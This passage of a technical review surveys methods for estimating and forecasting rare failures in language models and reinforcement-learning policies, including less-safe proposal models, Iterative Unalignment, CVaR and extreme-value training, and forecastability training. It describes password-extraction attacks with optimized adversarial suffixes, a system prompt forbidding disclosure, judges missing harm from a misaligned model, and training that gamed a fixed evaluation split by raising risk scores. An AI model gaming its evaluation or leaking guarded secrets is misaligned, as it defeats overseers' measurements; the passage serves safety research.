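A very unsafe variant would often give harmful replies, but they might be unlike the ones the original model would give, and their weights would then vary enormously. The researchers therefore kept the proposal close to the original model by blending some of the original's token probabilities into the variant's and by allowing a switch back to the original partway through a reply. After the switch, each token has the same probability under both models, so the rest of the reply doesn't affect the weight. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests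 and used one proposal for all requests.

With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, while 500 plain samples would have only about a 5% chance of including any failures. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, with the largest gains where those behaviours were rarest.

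These checks don't extend to probabilities much below 10⁻⁴. One harmful reply in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts for which all 10,000 plain samples were harmless. A prompt with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ would therefore be included only about 10% of the time, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high.

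### The effect of rewording a prompt

The same method can show how much a prompt's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the tested models. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.0015 with the riskiest rewording, which is 300 million times higher.

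The higher of those figures is easier to trust. When the researchers sampled plainly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear sooner. Checking the lower figure the same way would take around 200 billion samples to expect a single failure. The model may be that unlikely to comply, or the proposal may have missed the kind of harmful reply the original model would give to that wording.

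In either case, the score for one wording is weak evidence about the request in general, so an evaluation needs many wordings. Estimates that take little compute make this practical. They are also better inputs for forecasts across prompts than the probability of one fixed sentence, and Angell and colleagues used them in the test on unseen prompts described earlier.

### Estimates down to one in a billion

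*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* also keeps the prompt fixed and samples from an altered model, but it estimates the probabilities of much rarer events. It trains a copy of the original model to produce the event more often, while penalizing changes that would make the weights unstable.

A formula for the error shows why the penalty is necessary. Let r be the fraction of the proposal's outputs that show the event, and let v be the variance of the weights among those outputs, divided by the square of their mean. The number of samples needed for a 10% standard error is

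100 × (1 − r + v)/r.

A proposal that produces the event half the time, with equal weights, needs 100 samples. If further training raises r to 0.9 but also raises v to 9, it needs about 1,000. The training has made the event more common but the estimate worse, because the proposal now concentrates on a few ways of producing the event and neglects others.

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to build and tune their proposal, which are hard to collect when the event is extremely rare. Iterative Unalignment instead uses a separate training signal that has useful values even when the event doesn't occur. The signal can be broader than the event. For example, if the event is an agent deleting important data, the signal might reward any delete command, including ones that fail for lack of permission. Those failed attempts waste some samples but count as zero in the final estimate.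 A signal that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the proposal may never produce the forms of the event that the signal leaves out.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. They could independently measure the probabilities of these events, which were as low as 10⁻⁹. In the family of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities below 10⁻⁷, including the compute used to train the proposal.

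After training, 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 were enough to put 95% of repeated estimates within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the true probability, on average across events rarer than 10⁻⁷. These estimates are imprecise but still informative. If an event has probability 10⁻⁸, 128 plain samples would have roughly a one-in-800,000 chance of containing it. The researchers report the 95% range because a few runs can look accurate by luck when the largest weights are too rare to appear.

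During training, the method tracks the effective sample size to detect unstable weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* acknowledges that this check can't establish whether the proposal covers forms of the event that it has never produced. The independent measurements provide reassurance about coverage for the tested events, but a developer would not have such measurements for a new event.

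### A Markov chain instead of a new model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give each text a numerical score and run a Markov chain, a sequence in which each new text is a modified version of the last. The chain is biased towards higher-scoring texts by a known amount, so the researchers can correct for the bias afterwards. This method doesn't require them to build a proposal model. In their experiments, they measure the readability of stories from a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

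The Markov chain method avoids training a proposal distribution but, like splitting, can miss an isolated group of failures. Iterative Unalignment, a paper from a competing group, tested the method on events with known probabilities, and it found none rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

The chain also needs a score that rises as the text approaches the event. Readability varies by degree, but many failures either happen or don't. For such cases, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers an ideal score, which is the probability that the text so far will end in failure. Before the first token, that score equals the probability the developer is trying to estimate, so calculating it is no easier than the original problem.

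The table compares the main methods. Its last column gives the rarest events for which researchers have checked each method's estimates against an independent measurement.

| Method | What is random | Access needed | Failing examples needed | Rarest verified event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | Input | Model weights and input probabilities | Yes, the search must find some | About 10⁻⁹, with many zero estimates |
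| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Input | Final activations | No | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Input | Final activations | No | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Less safe variant (Angell and colleagues) | Reply | Model weights | Yes, to build and tune the proposal | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Iterative Unalignment | Reply | Model weights | No, but needs a training signal | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Reply | Repeated generation and a score | No, but needs a graded score | About 10⁻⁵ |

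Most of these methods are unavailable to an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies.

### Errors by automated judges

The estimates near 10⁻⁹ concern events that software can check exactly. Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, and Angell and colleagues have another language model rate each reply from 0 to 1, counting ratings of 0.75 or higher as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge doesn't recognize.

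For rare events, a judge's false alarms usually matter more than its misses. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply one time in a million. A judge that misses half of these replies halves the estimate. If it also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. By the 3/M rule, a judge must check three million harmless replies without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million.

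The judge's false alarms could also affect the finding that most prompts eventually get a harmful answer. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 10,000 replies to each. The judge seems to be better than this, because it flagged nothing on about 82% of Olmo-3-7B's prompts. That would be very unlikely if its false-alarm rate on every prompt were much above two in 100,000. If the rate is similar for the other models, false alarms could explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama's 74%.

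Importance sampling makes false alarms less frequent, but each one can distort the estimate much more. Suppose half of the proposal's replies are ordinary refusals, which the original model gives almost every time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a test of 1,000 replies, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the true probability of one in a million. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, about 5% of tests contain such an error, and the other 95% give estimates near the truth. A developer can therefore find most of the error by reading the few flagged replies with the largest weights.

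Misses are harder to find this way, because a harmful reply that the judge passes looks the same as a harmless one. Wu and Hilton suggest that a developer could define an event by the judge's verdict, for example as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether some code contains bugs. That makes the probability well defined, but it could be quite different from the true rate of buggy code.

### Long agent runs

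Long agent runs make the weights unstable for the same reason that long robot tasks do, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.02 or 0.98, so that the proposal is very close to the original model. For replies of 500 tokens, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 820 equally weighted ones, which is their effective sample size. For agent runs of 100,000 tokens, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by about 2 × 10¹⁷. For the long runs to do as well as the short replies, every ratio would have to stay within about 0.14% of 1.

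This problem affects reasoning models even when their answers are short, because the weight must include the reasoning that led to the answer. Responses from tools and users don't add to the weight as long as the original model and the proposal would receive the same response to the same message. But Angell and colleagues point out that estimating failures over a conversation requires a simulator for the user. They tested only single replies from models without a reasoning step.

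Blending in the original model also controls their weights less well as outputs get longer. If the original model supplies a tenth of each token's probability, no single ratio can exceed 10, but the product over 50 tokens can reach 10⁵⁰. Switching back to the original model early keeps most ratios at exactly 1, which works well when the opening of a reply largely determines whether it will be harmful. But an agent may go wrong hours into a task. The proposal then has to make that later step more likely, and a developer who doesn't know which step matters has to alter many of them.

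## Does training against tail losses make them predictable?

Training against tail losses can make a policy's worst runs less bad, but it doesn't generally make the remaining losses easier to forecast. The methods below reward a policy for lower losses, and none includes forecast error in its training objective. Some fit a tail distribution during training, but they use the fit to reduce losses, not to make the tail more regular.

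### Lower tails and predictable tails

Suppose one task in 100 has a regret above 0.10 and one in 1,000 has a regret above 0.20. A straight line through these points on the log survival plot forecasts that one in 100,000 has a regret above 0.40. In this example, the true value is 0.80, because regret rises faster beyond the evaluation's range. The table shows two ways in which training might lower this tail.

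| | One task in 100 | One task in 1,000 | Forecast for one in 100,000 | True value for one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Every regret halved | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Only the common failures reduced | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Halving every regret halves both the forecast and the true value, so the forecast is still too low by a factor of two. In a generalized Pareto fit, the scale σ halves while the shape ξ stays the same. The absolute error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and users are better off, but the developer has no more reason than before to trust the extrapolation.

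In the last row, training has fixed only the failures common enough to appear during training. No task has become worse, yet the forecast is now too low by a factor of ten. Conversely, a policy with a regret of 0.5 on every task performs badly, but its tail regret is perfectly predictable.

### Training on the worst runs

Ordinary policy-gradient training runs the policy many times, then adjusts its parameters to make the actions from high-return runs more likely. CVaR training tries to raise the average return of the worst fraction α of runs. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a way to do this from samples. After a batch of B runs, their method finds the return q that a fraction α of the runs fall below, and estimates the gradient as

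(1/αB) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log P(run i),

where the sum covers only runs with a return Rᵢ of at most q. The last factor is the change in the parameters that would make run i more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is negative or zero, the update makes these runs less likely, especially the worst ones.

Applying the ordinary formula to the worst runs without subtracting q would give the wrong answer, because changing the policy also changes which runs count as the worst. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the resulting error is arbitrarily large.

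The method was tested on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once and α = 0.05. The trained policy had a lower average score than one from ordinary training but a higher average over its worst 5% of games. It was less likely to leave deep empty columns, which can earn a large bonus when a long piece arrives but bring the stack closer to the top.

With 1,000 games per update, only 50 affect the gradient. With 200 games and α = 0.01, only two do. In that case, importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast.

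### Blindness to success

Discarding most runs wastes data and can stop the policy from learning at all. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues demonstrate this in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a maze in which the short path to the goal crosses a zone that is guarded 20% of the time. When present, the guard deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The average loss is therefore 6.4 points over all crossings, but about 76 over the worst 5%, so a cautious agent should take the longer path.

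The agent trained with standard CVaR never learned to take the long path. During training, it took that path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but those runs went well, so none was among the worst 5% used for the update. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In most updates, the worst runs had reached neither the guard nor the goal and all had the same return of −32, so Rᵢ − q was zero for every run in the sum and the policy didn't change.

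They prove that escaping from such a plateau can be extremely unlikely. If a fraction β of runs share the lowest return, and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2B(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 runs per update, this is below one in ten million even for a million updates.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with all runs and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α, so the policy learns from successes early. The cross-entropy method also makes difficult conditions more common, such as mazes where the guard imposes a large penalty. With only the first part, the agent learned the short path, and with only the second, it still failed to learn from successful runs. With both, it learned the long path.

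In a driving game with α = 0.01, the combination reduced the average loss in the worst runs by 28%. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training in that game, even on CVaR itself. To use the combination, a developer must be able to control the training conditions.

Later methods try to learn from every run without that control. *Return Capping* keeps all runs but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. If the cap equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, maximizing the average capped return leads to that policy. But the developer needs this quantile before finding the policy.

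In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) add a quantile term to the CVaR objective. They do this because CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, and an agent can learn quantiles step by step from all its runs. They tested the method on tasks with an obvious cautious choice. In one, a lunar lander received a random bonus or penalty, averaging zero, for landing on the right half of the ground. Only their agents learned to land on the left almost every time. They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from any starting point.

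All these experiments concern the worst 1% to 20% of runs, which is far from the tail of a large deployment. Suppose a policy has a regret of 1 on one task in a million. That task adds at most 0.00002 to the CVaR over the worst 5%, so fixing it would barely improve the training objective. The task may not even appear during training. Greenberg and colleagues trained their driving agent on 500 batches of 400 runs, and without the altered sampling, those runs would have had only an 18% chance of including a one-in-a-million condition.

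### Group-robust and tilted losses

Group-robust training divides the training tasks into known groups and lowers the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld, for example, a developer could treat layouts with many traps as a group. Training would then concentrate on those layouts whenever they had the highest average loss, even if they were rare. This protects against changes in how common the groups are, but the developer must be able to identify each group and have examples of it.

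A tilted loss needs no groups. It replaces the average loss with

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss)),

where a larger t puts more emphasis on high losses. For the ten layouts in the first section, whose average regret was 0.13, the tilted loss is 0.16 for t = 1 and 0.47 for t = 10, and it approaches the highest regret, 0.70, as t grows. Unlike CVaR, it gives every task some weight, but at t = 10 the worst layout already gets 97% of it. Neither loss can give weight to a kind of task that is missing from the training data.

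### Extreme value theory inside training

A fitted tail lets training aim at losses rarer than those in the batch. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs above a threshold u. The estimated CVaR over the worst one run in N is then

u + [Q(N) − u + σ]/(1 − ξ),

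where Q(N) is the extrapolated quantile. Suppose one run in 100 exceeds u, and σ is 1. For the worst one run in 10,000, the estimate lies 1.9 above u when ξ is −0.5, 5.6 above it when ξ is 0, and 38 above it when ξ is 0.5. The training signal therefore depends heavily on the estimate of ξ.

Davar and colleagues choose the threshold with an automated series of goodness-of-fit tests. If no threshold fits satisfactorily, they average the worst observed costs instead. Their method outperformed that average in simulations, and they also applied it to hedging a financial option. But they find the gradient by changing one parameter at a time and running the policy again, so a network with 10,000 parameters would need 10,001 batches for a single update.

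Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this obstacle by calculating σ and ξ directly from the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses over the threshold:

ξ = (S² − Ȳ²)/(2S²),

σ = Ȳ(S² + Ȳ²)/(2S²).

Software can differentiate these formulas with respect to all the network's parameters at once. In the hedging experiments, the resulting policies behaved under normal conditions much like those from ordinary CVaR training, but they lost less in extreme scenarios. This estimate of ξ is always below 0.5, so it understates the risk from heavier tails.

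Training can lower the estimated tail without lowering the true tail. Suppose the excesses have a mean and variance of 1, which gives ξ = 0 and σ = 1. Training then removes some of the largest observed excesses, so the mean falls to 0.9 and the variance to 0.5. The formulas then give ξ = −0.31, which means the estimated tail has an upper limit. The estimated CVaR for the worst one run in 10,000 falls from 5.6 above the threshold to 3.1, even if the losses too rare to appear in the batch haven't changed.

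This training also doesn't reward the policy for bringing its tail closer to a generalized Pareto distribution. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the goodness-of-fit tests to choose a threshold, but no gradient passes through that choice. They point out that passing the tests doesn't prove that the tail has that shape.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji et al., 2023) models the tail of an agent's returns with the same distribution. The resulting agents had a higher CVaR than the baselines and slightly lower total rewards. The agents almost never failed, even when risky behaviour led to a penalty only 3% of the time. Somayaji and colleagues attribute this to the better model of the tail. A 3% event would still appear about 30 times in 1,000 runs.

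### A limit on extreme costs

Some agents have a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, which must stay below a limit. Standard methods limit only the average cost, so many individual runs can exceed the limit. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs above the average and require that

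average cost + a high quantile of the excess ≤ limit.

For example, if the excesses are exponential with a mean of 4, their 90% quantile is 9.2, so with a limit of 25, the average cost must be at most 15.8. The method also trains more often on runs with extreme costs or rewards, and it reuses data from earlier policies to make the fit less noisy.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation and robot movement. The average cost fell below the limit early in training and stayed there, while returns were comparable to those of a standard method that limits only the average. They describe this as zero constraint violations, but individual runs could still have exceeded the limit, because their plots show average costs and their main guarantee concerns the expected cost.

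The fit described the training data better than a normal distribution did. But the average is a low threshold for extreme value theory. If costs are exponential, 37% of runs lie above it. Gao and colleagues say the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together, and suggest first transforming the costs to spread them out. Zhou found with toxicity scores that a transformation can also change the estimated shape of the tail considerably.

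They report good results from fitting only 20 samples. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of ξ would then be at least 0.22 if the true ξ is 0. This may be accurate enough to steer training away from high costs, but not to forecast a one-in-a-million cost.

### Training for the best of many replies

A related method extrapolates to the best outcomes rather than the worst. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies to one prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. (N here counts replies, not deployment tasks.) Ordinary training raises the average reward of a single reply, although the user sees only the best one. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) train for the best of many replies while sampling far fewer.

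They assume that the upper part of each prompt's reward distribution is shaped like a normal distribution, so the expected highest reward is approximately the mean of the top quarter of rewards plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple is about 2.7 for 128 replies and 3.6 for 512. Training can therefore raise the expected highest reward by improving the top quarter of replies or by making their rewards more varied.

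With 64 replies per prompt in training, the best of 128 replies scored 13.7 on average with the new method and 12.1 with GRPO, a standard method that compares each reply with the others in its group. A separate language model judge chose the new method's replies in 61% of comparisons. The gains persisted with only 16 replies per prompt in training and 512 at deployment.

When Li and colleagues extrapolated further, setting the training formula for 512 replies instead of 128, the improvement in the best of 512 fell from 1.5 points to 0.5. They attribute this to the trade-off between bias and noise in small samples.

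These results concern the best outcomes, not the worst. Training that raises a policy's upper tail could leave its lower tail unchanged, or worsen it by making all its replies more varied.

### Regret accumulated while learning

Theorists have studied the tail of regret most precisely in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. Its regret is the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm. The best algorithms' expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of plays, T.

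Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret have very heavy regret tails. For normally distributed payoffs with a known variance, the probability that the regret exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x, up to values of x proportional to T. In symbols,

log P(regret > x)/log x → −1.

This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, cut off because the regret can't grow faster than T.

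A two-armed example shows where the tail comes from. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Over a million plays, an optimized algorithm chooses B about 680 times on average, for an expected regret of about 68. But if A gives no reward on its first 20 plays, the algorithm has enough evidence to avoid it for nearly all of the million plays, and the regret is about 100,000.

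The probability of this bad start is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. With ten million plays, the algorithm would need only three or four more failures to abandon A. The probability would fall by a factor of about 20, but the loss would be ten times as large. For these payoffs, the tail falls as x^(−1.32), somewhat faster than the 1/x tail for normal payoffs.

The algorithm achieves its low expected regret by testing arms that look bad as rarely as possible, which leaves it vulnerable to early bad luck. It is also sensitive to wrong assumptions. If normal payoffs have twice the variance the algorithm assumes, the probability of regret above x falls only as x^(−1/2), and expected regret grows at least roughly as √T instead of log T.

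More exploration makes the tail lighter. If the algorithm in the example explored twice as much, A would have to fail about 40 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, but the expected regret would roughly double. A simpler rule plays each arm 5,000 times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Its expected regret is 500, about seven times that of the optimized algorithm, but the probability of committing to the wrong arm is below 10⁻²².

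Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, determine the best possible trade-off between expected regret and the probability of large regret. They show that if expected regret is allowed to grow as a power of T, an algorithm can make the probability of a much larger regret fall exponentially in a power of T. They also prove that no algorithm with the same growth in expected regret can make this probability fall faster. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) studies the same question for more general payoffs.

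These theorems concern regret that accumulates while an algorithm learns, and the randomness comes from repeating the learning process on one problem. Q(N) instead describes how a fixed policy's regret varies across tasks, so the theorems can't be used to forecast it for a trained policy. They do show that a heavy tail can be predictable, because Fan and Glynn can calculate how fast the tail falls from the payoff distributions, without running the algorithm.

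## Can a policy be trained so that its worst losses are easy to forecast?

A developer can add a forecast's error to the training loss, so that training favours policies whose losses the forecast predicts well. Schwarzer and Niekum did this with the Gumbel-tail method. On new sets of tasks, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14 in a gridworld and about 60 in a small language model. Much of the gain in the language model probably came from pushing the highest risk scores closer together. When they limited this effect, the error fell by a factor of only three to five.

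### Policies that are easy to evaluate

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to earn high returns and to be easy to evaluate. Their objective is

average return − β × average squared error of the estimated return,

where both averages run over the policy's possible starting states. A larger β gives up more return for accuracy.

The policy runs for a few steps from each of a few fixed starting states, and a predictor uses the returns from these runs to estimate the policy's return from any other state. Most of the experiments used five starting states and 10 or 25 steps from each, which added less than 1% to the number of steps the policy took in each training update.

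Training begins with ordinary policy updates, which also produce examples for the predictor. It then alternates between fitting the predictor to the returns of recent policies and updating the policy with the predictor held fixed. The policy can reduce the predictor's error by acting more predictably in deployment, or by behaving during the test in ways that reveal more about its deployment return.

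If the predictor never changes, training a policy to be easier to predict can lower its return. Suppose policy A has an average return of 10 and a squared error of 4, while policy B has a return of 9 and a squared error of 1. A has the higher objective when β = 0.1 (10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6, against 8.9 for B), but B has the higher objective when β = 1 (8 against 6). Deshmukh and colleagues prove that with a fixed predictor, raising β can never increase either the return or the error of the best policy under the objective. In three simple video games, raising β with a fixed predictor lowered both. When they kept updating the predictor, returns stayed close to those from ordinary training and the error generally remained low.

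They then compared the whole method with ordinary training on three simulated robots. For the ordinary policies, they estimated returns from logged runs using standard methods. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates, with the best standard method for each robot.

| Robot | Error, evaluation-aware training | Error, ordinary training | Return relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
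| HalfCheetah | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.05 |
| Reacher | 13.9 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 16.5 | 15.8 | 1.00 |

The improvement on Reacher is large. The differences on the other two robots could easily be due to chance.

In a separate navigation task, the test area had no obstacles and the agent's steps were twice as long as in deployment. The learned predictor still had an error of 1.65, compared with 2.11 for the best standard method on an ordinary policy. But the evaluation-aware policy was hardly easier to evaluate with the standard methods. Deshmukh and colleagues applied all three to both policies and found errors of 4.13, 1.97 and 2.21 for the evaluation-aware policy, and 4.03, 2.11 and 2.31 for the ordinary one. Most of the gain in this task therefore seems to come from the predictor.

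As a side effect, the policy updates also favour less random behaviour, even where the prediction of the average return is already correct. The true average is unknown, so the updates compare the prediction with the return of a single run, and the expected squared difference then includes the variance of the returns.

This objective does little to improve predictions in the tail. If the prediction is wrong by 100 on one starting state in a million, that state adds only 0.01 to the average squared error.

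### The forecastability loss

Schwarzer and Niekum apply the same idea to the highest risk scores. They replace the learned predictor with the Gumbel-tail line, which is simple enough for a developer to check by hand. Their method, forecastability training, works as follows:

1. Collect many training sets of M + N tasks each.
2. Split each set at random into M tasks that act as an evaluation and N tasks that act as a deployment.
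3. Fit a line to the highest evaluation scores and forecast the highest deployment scores.
4. Calculate the weighted squared error of these forecasts.
5. Add a penalty for changes to the policy's normal behaviour, update the policy to reduce the total, and return to step 2 with a new split.

The loss in the fourth step is

Σ wⱼ × (forecast of the j-th highest deployment score − actual score)².

About one task in N/j reaches the j-th highest of N scores, so one deployment set is enough to check the forecast at many deployment sizes. With M = 44 and N = 891, the loss covers the 19 highest deployment scores. They are weighted so that every tenfold increase in deployment size counts equally. The highest score gets 14% of the weight, the second-highest 17%, and the 19th less than 1%.

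The current version of the paper penalizes forecasts that are too high as much as forecasts that are too low because, as explained earlier, the forecast's usual upward bias is not a reliable safety margin. An earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes that bias as favourable to safety.

Both the line and the deployment scores depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient passes through both. With one fixed split, training can therefore lower the loss by changing the scores of individual tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum found that it raised the scores of particular tasks in the evaluation half and did not change those in the deployment half. The loss on new task sets was then orders of magnitude higher than on the training sets. Drawing a new split at every step removes most of the benefit of changing individual tasks, because each task moves between the halves.

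Scoring every task at every step would take a lot of compute, so the main experiments rescored each whole set every five steps and only its 296 highest-scoring tasks at the steps in between.

### The mask against riskier policies

When a forecast is too low, training can correct it by lowering the highest deployment scores or by raising the evaluation scores until the forecast line reaches the highest deployment scores. Raising the evaluation scores makes the policy more dangerous. This happened in an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret. After 50 training steps with a fixed split, the forecast's squared error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

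The main version of the method prevents this with an "improving-only mask", which discards any part of the gradient that would raise a risk score. A deployment score therefore affects the update only when it exceeds the forecast.

The effect of lowering an evaluation score on the forecast depends on the score's rank. Suppose a line passes through a score of −2 at one task in 100 and −1 at one in 1,000, so it forecasts 1 at one in 100,000. If training lowers the first score to −3, the line gets steeper and the forecast rises to 3. Training with the mask can therefore raise a forecast that is too low, but only by reducing the risk of the less extreme tasks.

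With the same fixed split, adding the mask cut the highest leak probability to about 3 × 10⁻¹² but raised the forecast's squared error from 2.9 to 6.4. The final method, which uses the mask, new splits and four times as many steps, lowered both. These runs differ in several ways, so they don't show how much each change contributed. The mask is also not a guarantee, because all tasks share the policy's parameters and an update that lowers one score may raise another.

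### Traps in a gridworld

The gridworld experiment uses exact regret as the risk score. Each layout is an 8 × 8 grid with a goal at least five steps from the start, and the agent has ten moves. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.01 for each step, and −1 for a trap. The agent can see the whole layout. The rare trap layouts have a trap density of 75%. Because the grid is small and moves are deterministic, Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate the agent's expected regret exactly by working backwards from the last move.

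They first trained a small neural network to maximize its return. They then fine-tuned it on 20 task sets and tested the forecast on five new sets, with M = 96 and N = 1,920. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on the same tasks to maximize return. They also tried calibration, which leaves the policy unchanged and replaces each forecast with a × forecast + b, where a and b come from the errors on the training sets.

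| Policy | Reduction in squared error | Reduction with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 6-fold |
| Return maximization | 15-fold | 26-fold |
| Forecastability training | 14-fold | 52-fold |

Without calibration, forecastability training did no better than return maximization. Whatever its training objective, an agent that learns to avoid traps has lower regret on the rare layouts, so they stand out less from the rest.

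Calibration can remove only errors that are predictable from the forecast, so the larger gain from calibration suggests that forecastability training left errors that were more consistent across task sets.

Forecastability training also made the agent better at the task. It raised the mean return by 27% and cut the worst regret on new task sets by a factor of 3.5, compared with 18% and a factor of 2.6 for return maximization.

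### The password game

To test language models without using dangerous information, Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B a system prompt that contained a one-token password and told the model never to reveal it. Each user prompt tried to extract the password. A prompt's elicitation probability was the probability that the reply would begin with the password, which can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model.

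All but six of the 1,870 prompts for each password came from four families of moderately hard attacks. The remaining six prompts ended with text that an automated search had optimized to make the model leak. They made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

The researchers trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, or 75 with calibration. Calibration alone, direct risk minimization (which trains the model to lower the leak probability on every prompt), and the two combined each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. An earlier version of the paper gave direct risk minimization a factor of about 16 because the researchers had mistakenly used different plotting positions for its forecasts.

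The factor of 60 is an average of the ratios from ten training runs. The average squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.07, a factor of 44. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 57 before training and 1.8 afterwards.

Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At such a low probability, a forecast wrong by a factor of 100 would not change any decision about release. The experiment is evidence that training can make forecasts more accurate, but the extra accuracy had little practical value for this model.

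### How much did the model change?

A developer might accept a less accurate forecast if forecastability training damaged the model's other abilities. Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much the training changed the model, using the KL divergence between the original and trained models' next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. The result depends greatly on which token they measured.

| Token measured | Forecastability training | Direct risk minimization | Ratio |
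|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.0064 | 0.95 | 149 |
| First token of the reply, with thinking disabled | 1.35 | 2.44 | 1.8 |

By default, Qwen3 begins its response with a token that opens a block of written reasoning. The original model produces this token with probability 0.999 whatever the prompt, so a small divergence there is weak evidence that the model still answers normally. The second row measures divergence at the token that the risk score uses, where both methods changed the model considerably.

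Full replies favour forecastability training more clearly than the second row does. With thinking enabled, the models from forecastability training answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, about as many as the original model's 15. The models from direct risk minimization answered zero to nine normally, and most often stopped after their reasoning without giving an answer.

### Squeezing the tail or straightening it

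Training can make a forecast more accurate without making the tail more regular. Suppose the highest log-probabilities in a task set range from −30 to −2, and training moves all of them to between −101 and −100. Any one of them is then a good forecast of the highest, even if the tail is as irregular as before. On a perfectly straight tail, halving the spread of the log-probabilities cuts the forecast's squared error to a quarter.

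The improvement from squeezing is real, but a developer may want to know whether the tail has also become straighter. To estimate this, Schwarzer and Niekum first undo any increases in risk. They then stretch the trained model's log-probabilities by a constant factor until their spread matches that of a straightened copy of the original tail, and recalculate the improvement, which they call the spread-normalized factor. A value above 1 means that the forecast is better than the original even without the squeezing.

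They calculated it for the main method and three variants. One variant replaces the mask with an anchor constraint, which penalizes any rise in a score above its original value but allows a score that training has lowered to return to that value. Another keeps the mask and adds a spread constraint, which penalizes changes in the spread of the highest scores. The third, which they call minimal-change training, uses both constraints and no mask.

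The tests used toxic prompts from WildChat and a harder version of the password game, whose system prompt treats the user as an attacker.

| Training | Improvement, password game | Spread-normalized | Improvement, WildChat | Spread-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (main method) | 185 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 0.18 |
| Anchor constraint | 1,091 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| Mask and spread constraint | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
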